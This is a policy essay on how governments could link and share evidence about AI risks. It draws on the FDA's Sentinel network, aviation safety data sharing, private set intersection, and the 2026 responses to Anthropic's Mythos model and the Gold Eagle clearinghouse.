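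Regulators in other industries act before a product reaches the market. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies have to submit their plans for clinical trials before they test a drug on people. Kwon and Casper consider two ways to decide when an internal model should trigger duties. A law could use criteria based on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive systems. These criteria target the risk well, but a regulator can't easily check them from outside. A threshold for the computing power a company uses to train or run the model is easier to check, but it will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

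A law could use both a measure of computing power and a test of what the model does. Computing power would suit the duty to notify the regulator, since an unnecessary notice is little burden to a developer. The regulator would then know which model to ask about, and what the model does could determine whether the developer has to do anything more demanding.

### Employees who come forward

An employee who knows that Heron exists can report it. SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue if developers do. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

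The protection covers fewer people than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments limited it to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains Heron may not be covered, although she might well be the first to notice something alarming.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they disclose to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, at least for what they told evaluators. If California wants outside organisations to verify companies' claims, it should protect staff who answer those organisations' questions.

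The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper. The European AI Office runs an inbox where people who work with developers can anonymously report breaches, follow their case and answer questions. Its general complaints tool is less useful for hidden models, because it requires people to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

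Whistleblower schemes can't replace routine reporting. Before they report anything, employees have to recognise a problem, know that it matters legally and accept a risk to their careers. They are more likely to report a scandal than to tell a regulator how an internal model is normally used, and a regulator that doesn't know this can't easily spot abnormal use.

### Who pays for the checking

Developers usually pay for evidence that the law obliges them to produce. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes it as given that companies must bear the costs of regulation. There is also a good economic reason for developers to pay: if taxpayers funded all the testing, a developer would ignore its cost when deciding how risky a model to build.

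Paying for an auditor is harder to arrange than paying for a test, because the auditor is supposed to be independent of the company that pays. Independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, and Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, has pointed to this conflict. Her law bars auditors from work in which a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. It also bars them from assigning staff who were responsible for the same subject at the company within the past year, but it does not stop the company from choosing and paying its auditor.

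Suppose an auditor has five AI developers as clients, each paying it $4 million. If one leaves over an unfavourable report, the auditor loses a fifth of its income. If the developers instead paid the same fees to the state, and the state chose and paid the auditor, none of them could punish an unfavourable report by leaving. The auditor would then have to worry about pleasing the state, but that is a smaller problem as long as the state wants accurate reports.

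American states already have a basis for such a scheme. According to KPMG, at least one of the new state laws makes each large developer pay a proportionate share of the state's cost of administering it. That money covers officials' work, but a legislature could extend the charge to audits. A charge based on revenue would also be easier on smaller developers than a fixed fee.

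## How the separate sources can be combined

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals. The company that hosts a triage model knows that 200 of them depend on it, and the health regulator knows that 300 have no fallback if their triage software fails. The hospitals in most danger are those on both lists. If the company and the regulator exchange only their totals, they can tell only that between 0 and 200 hospitals are on both. A day without the model could therefore be a nuisance, or it could leave 200 emergency departments with no working triage system.

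An analyst could guess that 60 of the 200 dependent hospitals lack a fallback, by assuming that the overall rate of 30% applies to them. But small hospitals may be more likely both to buy this model and to have no fallback, as in the table, so the guess could be too low.

| | Hospitals | Depend on the model | Have no fallback | Possible number on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 170 | 280 | 50 to 170 |
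| Large | 600 | 30 | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 50 to 190 |

Only 120 small hospitals have a fallback, so at least 50 of the 170 that depend on the model must lack one. Making the same guess within each group gives about 120 hospitals in danger, twice the first estimate. Finer totals help, but the range is still wide. Splitting the hospitals into smaller groups would narrow it but would also reveal more about each hospital, and the total for a group of one is that hospital's record. Somebody has to match the two lists hospital by hospital to get the real number.

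### Matching lists without revealing them

Record linkage means finding the entries in separate records that refer to the same person or organisation. It is easy if both lists use the same licence number. But often the host has only a billing name, such as "Northfield Health Services Ltd", while the regulator lists "Northfield General Hospital". Linkage software then compares names, addresses and other details and scores how likely two entries are to match. If 130 hospitals appear in both lists and the software misses a tenth of the matches, it will report 117.

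The host and the regulator may both be unwilling to hand over their lists. The host's customer list is valuable to competitors, and the regulator's list names hospitals that an attacker could cripple. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods, lets two parties learn which entries their lists share without revealing the rest. One version reveals only the number of shared entries.

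Scrambling the licence numbers with a public formula wouldn't be enough, because the regulator could scramble all 1,000 numbers itself and look up the results. Each side therefore adds a secret of its own:

1. Both sides turn every licence number on their lists into another number, using the same public formula.
2. The host raises each of its 200 numbers to a secret power, *a*, and sends the results to the regulator. The regulator raises its 300 numbers to its own secret power, *b*, and sends those to the host. The arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime number, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards.
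3. The host raises the regulator's 300 numbers to the power *a*, shuffles them and sends them back. The regulator raises the host's 200 numbers to the power *b*.
4. The regulator now has both lists, scrambled with both secrets. The order of scrambling makes no difference, since (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, so a hospital on both lists produces the same number twice. The regulator counts the matches and gets 130.

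In a small example, the arithmetic wraps round at 23. If a hospital's number is 5, *a* is 3 and *b* is 7, the host turns 5 into 10 and the regulator turns 10 into 14. If the regulator goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14 again. Because the host shuffled the regulator's list, the regulator can't tell which of its 300 hospitals matched. Companies already use such methods. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (2019), by researchers at Google, describes a version for measuring how much people spent after seeing an advertisement, without the advertiser and Google exchanging customer lists.

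The method keeps the lists private but does not check that they are accurate. A host could leave out some customers without anyone noticing, so the regulator still needs the power to inspect the host's records. Repeated use can also expose individual hospitals. If the regulator adds one hospital to its list and the count rises from 130 to 131, it learns that this hospital is a customer. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of runs and refuse very short lists. An extreme result also reveals information, since a count of 200 would mean that all of the host's customers lack a fallback.

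A count of 130 shows that there is a problem but not which hospitals need help. The regulator could use another version of the method that reveals the shared names, if the law allows. Or the host could write to all 200 customers and ask those without a fallback to contact the regulator, which would get help to the right hospitals without either side disclosing its list.

### A proposal for linked monitoring

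In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed that governments link evidence in this way for AI as a whole. Under their "interconnected post-deployment monitoring", governments would connect different kinds of information about AI in use, and then connect that information to particular measures against risk. For example, usage data might show that most recruiters screen CVs with the same few systems, and incident reports might show that one of these systems marks people down because of their names. A regulator with both sources would know that the fault probably affects applicants across the whole job market.

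They list data points that governments could start requesting from hosts and from application developers, the companies that build products on top of a model. The table gives a selection.

| Data point | What it could show | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by industry | A critical sector's over-reliance on one model | Competitors could spot gaps in the market | The US Census Bureau's business survey |
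| Minutes a month that a model is unavailable | Harm from failures as reliance grows | Customers already demand reliability | British monitoring of payment companies |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | Which uses regulators should examine first | Commercially sensitive | US monitoring of how people use medicines |
| Applications' access to tools, such as a web browser | How far AI could act on its own | May reveal proprietary designs | None, since this is specific to AI |
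| Anonymised chats, shared with consent | Over-reliance on AI, flattery, failed safeguards | Privacy; people who agree to share may be unusual | Payment data sent to the UK statistics office |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and details help attackers | EU reporting by large online platforms |

The drawback listed for failures is less serious than it looks, because no customer has to worry about how many others fail on the same day. The same was true of the eight banks that shared a supplier.

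The precedents are good evidence that governments can collect such data, but most are not good evidence that governments can link them. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) receives card spending data from payment companies and publishes them for economic monitoring and research, as Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale*. The 2024 proposal describes these data as aggregated in one passage and anonymised in another. The difference matters because an analyst may be able to match anonymised records through a coded identifier, but can't match aggregate totals.

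Voluntary sharing is quicker to set up than compulsory sharing, but Stein and colleagues warn that it depends on goodwill and so may bring in data mainly from the more cooperative companies. For compulsory sharing, they point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics (ONS) require businesses to supply data. The Act would suit a count of hospitals that depend on a model. It would be less suited to telling a health regulator which hospitals those are, because the ONS collects data for statistics and generally can't pass on information that identifies a company. The regulator would need its own power to obtain the names.

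Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Its most practical suggestion is to ask for a single data point first, analyse it, judge whether it was useful and then decide what to ask for next. It also cites reviews of incident reporting in health care, which found that reports do most good when they lead to standard corrective actions. A government would therefore gain little from linking its records, even perfectly, if it had no plan for acting on the results.

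### Four ways to organise the exchange

| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Developers, hosts and deployers all report to it | It can link everything it receives | A single leak, budget cut or political order affects everything |
| Network of sector regulators | Each keeps its own records and answers common questions | Local knowledge, and no central store of secrets | Members may record things differently |
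| Neutral intermediary | A body that both sides trust holds the data and reports patterns | Companies share more if nobody can use the data to punish them | Regulators may lack the details they need to act |
| Exchange among companies | Developers warn one another directly | Speed and technical detail | It leaves out non-members and most of the people at risk |

American drug safety offers a direct comparison of the first two designs. Doctors, patients and drug companies report side effects to one agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After the FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The reports couldn't show whether the drug was worse than warfarin, the older treatment, because they didn't include the total number of people who took each drug or how many of them bled. Doctors also tend to report side effects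 of new drugs more readily than those they have known about for decades.

The FDA could check because Congress had ordered it in 2007 to build a monitoring network, now called Sentinel. Health insurers and hospital groups keep their own patient records but arrange them in a common format. A coordinating centre writes a program, and each member runs it on its own records and sends back only the results. In November 2012, the FDA announced that the pilot version of the network had found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more than new users of warfarin.

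The network also found a risk too rare for most single insurers to detect. It linked the first dose of RotaTeq, a rotavirus vaccine, to about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel obstruction per 100,000 infants who received it. The FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label in 2013.

A fast answer from a network can still miss important detail. In 2014, the FDA published a more careful study of more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Those on dabigatran had fewer strokes and deaths than those on warfarin, but more major bleeding in the stomach and gut. The first check had rightly calmed the general alarm but had missed this risk. Insurers' records show what doctors billed for, which often isn't enough. US law therefore lets the FDA order a company to run a new study of a drug on the market, but only after the agency finds that Sentinel and the existing reports can't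 answer the question.

The third design has been tested in aviation, where a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has pooled flight-recorder data and voluntary reports from pilots since 2007. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data with names removed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed not to use them to punish airlines or crews. That promise seems to work, since by 2021 the participating airlines accounted for 99% of US airline flights. Several airlines had each recorded a few warnings of high ground near the San Francisco Bay, which any one of them might have taken for chance. The programme combined these warnings in an early study, and the FAA changed how it guided aircraft there.

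The programme has been weaker at sharing its findings with the people who could use them. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2013 that FAA inspectors had limited access to the system, and in 2021 that the FAA still had work to do on predicting, ranking and communicating risks.

In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In data from October 2021 to December 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The board found this pattern in information the FAA already had. The FAA needed a rule requiring someone to move the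 helicopter route after a certain number of close encounters, not another source of data.

The Frontier Model Forum is the most developed information exchange among AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members' information-sharing agreement suits urgent technical warnings. If one developer discovers a new way round its safeguards, the others can test their own models the same afternoon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Forum could also be a single point of contact for national security agencies. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often members share information that could damage them. The Forum also can't find out whether a hospital has a fallback. Many organisations run open models themselves, and the developers of those models may not be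 members.

A network of sector regulators with a small coordinating centre seems best suited to the hospital problem, because the regulators already hold half the evidence and have the power to act on it. An intermediary would suit near misses, which developers are unlikely to report to anyone who can fine them. Neither would replace the companies' own exchange, which will usually be faster.

### Definitions, triggers and channels

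Sentinel works because its members agreed on a format first. AI has no such agreed format, and even "depends on the model" is ambiguous. It could describe a hospital that uses a model to tidy up letters or one that would have to sort patients on paper within an hour of losing it. A regulator and a host could agree to count only hospitals that would have to delay treatment if the model were unavailable for a day, though the host would need to get this information from its customers.

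Hosts could label customers with the industry codes that statistics offices use, as Stein and colleagues suggest for usage data. This would make totals comparable between hosts, but a software company that sells triage tools to 100 hospitals would be counted under software. Unless the host asked such customers which industries they serve, its figures would greatly understate how much hospitals depend on AI.

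The collision near Washington shows why an exchange also needs triggers, meaning findings that oblige someone to act. For example, if a state tester finds that a model can take over a simulated hospital network without help, the health regulator might have ten days to ask every hospital when it last restored its systems from backup. CSET has proposed part of such a system for the United States, in which a central body would pass reports of new hacking abilities to the Department of Homeland Security, which already works with the agencies responsible for each critical sector.

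A model that crosses the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). That label could also trigger checks in each sector. A water regulator, for example, would need to know only that a model had received the label, not the model's score.

A trigger that fires too often would waste effort. If six models a year each triggered a check that took two working days at each of 1,000 hospitals, the checks would take 12,000 working days a year. It would take less time if the first model of a new kind triggered a full check and later ones triggered a few questions about what has changed.

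Secure channels let people share a warning without sending every detail to everyone. Security agencies mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). A regulator could receive a report marked red on how an attack works, then send hospitals a notice marked clear on what to repair. States may not need new systems for this. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share developers' confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

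A developer can also prove that it knows something before it is safe to disclose it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it published cryptographic hashes of its notes on software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the contents. Once Anthropic publishes the notes, anybody can check that they match the hashes. This works better for a page of technical detail than for a hospital's licence number, which somebody could discover by hashing guesses until one matched.

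Information also has to go back to developers. If a host learned that 130 of its hospital customers had no fallback, it could send each update to ten hospitals first, or keep the old version running for another month, which it could do without knowing which hospitals lacked a fallback. CSET similarly argues that governments should share threat intelligence with AI companies, which often can't see who is trying to attack or steal their models.

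### What happened with Mythos

In April 2026, authorities had to combine these kinds of evidence quickly. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair important software first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials, including at the cybersecurity agency CISA, before the announcement.

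The warning reached the largest American banks on the same day. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to the Treasury. Five attended. The head of JPMorgan Chase could not, but his bank was an Anthropic partner and could use the model itself. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting three days later.

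This was very fast, but it was hard for anyone else to build on. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Treasury meeting produced no written record, public statement or rules. The bankers left with important information but no account of what to do with it. The article proposes that regulators decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, send a confidential summary afterwards, and require each institution's board to document its response.

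Regulators may prefer to leave no record, because a written summary can turn up in a lawsuit and limit what they do later. But according to the article, the banks' lawyers will write their own versions anyway, which regulators can neither see nor correct. A written summary also lets regulators of hospitals or power plants reuse what was said in a conversation they didn't attend.

Critical industries usually look to CISA for warnings, but two weeks after the announcement the agency had been briefed on Mythos and still could not use it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency was already using the model, and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly testing it. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. For about two months it had to rely on other people's accounts of Mythos, although it was the agency best placed to tell a water utility what the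 model could do. CISA received access in June, but Defense One (2026) reported a lack of clear parameters for using the model.

Second-hand accounts also introduce errors. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, issued on 28 April, wrongly dates the release to 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. The mistake was harmless, but the bulletin came three weeks after the bankers heard the news.

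Britain already had most of the necessary connections. AISI could test the model, and the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a standing group of authorities and financial firms, could discuss the results with the National Cyber Security Centre. On 22 April, the group's leaders said the industry was prepared, according to CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. On 15 May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to find and repair flaws faster, but said they were not introducing new expectations. The resilience group published more detailed guidance in June.

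By July, the Bank of England was warning of greater risks. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee worried about repairs as well as attacks, because firms that have to change their software much more often will make more mistakes and cause more failures. A tester who counts the flaws a model finds would see a higher count as progress for defenders. Combining that count with a supervisor's knowledge of how long a bank needs to test each repair can show when there are too many flaws to handle.

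Outsiders cannot tell whether April's reassurance was justified. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, explained in a letter to Parliament on 9 July that the Bank had gathered information from individual firms about their preparedness but could publish only an overall assessment. Naming weak banks would be reckless, but the Bank could publish a count, such as how many of the largest firms could rebuild their main systems within a set number of days.

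International sharing depended partly on personal contacts. Mint's *Anthropic will brief world's most powerful financial watchdog* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of regulators from the largest economies, after Bailey, the board's chair, personally asked. Access to the model also remained uneven. According to Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, European banks and regulators complained that they had too little access and feared that American banks would always get it first.

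The European Central Bank later gave banks until the end of October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, and asked them to map where they and their suppliers use AI. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that American regulators were also still asking banks basic questions that month, such as how they could shut down an AI agent. Evidence about the model had crossed the Atlantic within days, but six months later regulators were still collecting evidence about the banks.

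### Gold Eagle

The most lasting American response was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House (2026) launched on 14 July, 14 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. By late May, Mythos had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which anybody can reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. Without coordination, a bank, a cloud company and a government agency could each spend a week on the same flaw.

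Gold Eagle links reports of flaws from companies and agencies. A team of government and industry engineers confirms the flaws, decides which are most urgent and works on repairs (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The Record reports that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build the system that receives the reports. The design combines two of the four approaches in the table: a central store that the government runs, and voluntary participation by companies that have to trust it.

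That trust is uncertain. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that the Treasury had promised banks that the results of scans of their systems would stay private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse built to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned them about disclosing sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them and for what purpose. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) pointed out in July that some of the legal protection for companies that share such information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. A senior official told reporters that the project would be in serious difficulty without a renewal.

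The White House would not name the participating companies, and there are no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to repair. One useful figure would be the median time from when a flaw is reported to when most users have installed the repair. If it fell from 60 days to 20 while reports doubled, the clearinghouse would be working well.

### Privacy, secrets and surveillance

The strongest reason for caution is that linked evidence is more dangerous than its parts. A list of hospitals that use a model is commercially sensitive, and a list of hospitals without a fallback is worrying, but a list of the hospitals on both would show an attacker which ones to target. Even careful companies leak information. In April, Anthropic investigated a report that members of a private online forum had got into Mythos through one of its suppliers' systems, according to Raconteur's *UK Regulators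 and Banks to Hold Urgent Meeting*. Whoever links the records should therefore keep the hospitals' names only as long as it takes to contact them, and use a count instead wherever that is enough.

Most of the linking in this section concerns organisations and needs no private conversations, but chat logs contain them. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. A government could follow Sentinel's example and send its questions to the logs' host instead of collecting the logs. The host would run the analysis and return only totals for large groups. The choice of question matters as much as where the data are held, because the same technology could count how many people asked for help with a cyberattack or how many people in a particular town asked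 how to organise a protest. An independent body should approve the questions and publish a list of them.

Companies have some reason to worry that a government might use their information for other purposes. While the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, the Department of Defense, which oversees the agency, was calling the company a supply chain risk. A developer in such a dispute might hesitate to send officials its customer list. Laws can restrict the use of shared data to safety, as the FAA's promise to airlines does. But Stein and colleagues cite research on medicines and weedkillers in which full confidentiality let commercial interests conflict with public safety.

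Trade secrets are easier to protect because a regulator rarely needs to know how a model works to find out how many hospitals would struggle without it. The regulator can also publish figures for a whole industry, as statistics offices do. But if one host has nearly all the customers, the industry total is close to that company's own figure, and the regulator may have to keep it confidential or publish it late.

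Sharing evidence can also blur who is responsible for acting on it. When the chair of the Treasury Committee asked which part of the British system led on AI cyber risks to finance, Bailey answered that regulators, government and security authorities shared the responsibility. According to a footnote in his letter, the Treasury is the lead department for the sector's resilience. The American arrangements were less stable. CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported in October that the agency had no visible part in the White House's newest AI security project.

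If five bodies receive the same warning, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. The simplest safeguard is to name one official for each trigger who must either order the check or record why they didn't. In the hospital example, that official would be at the health regulator, since the host can't order a hospital to buy a backup system and a state tester has probably never seen one.
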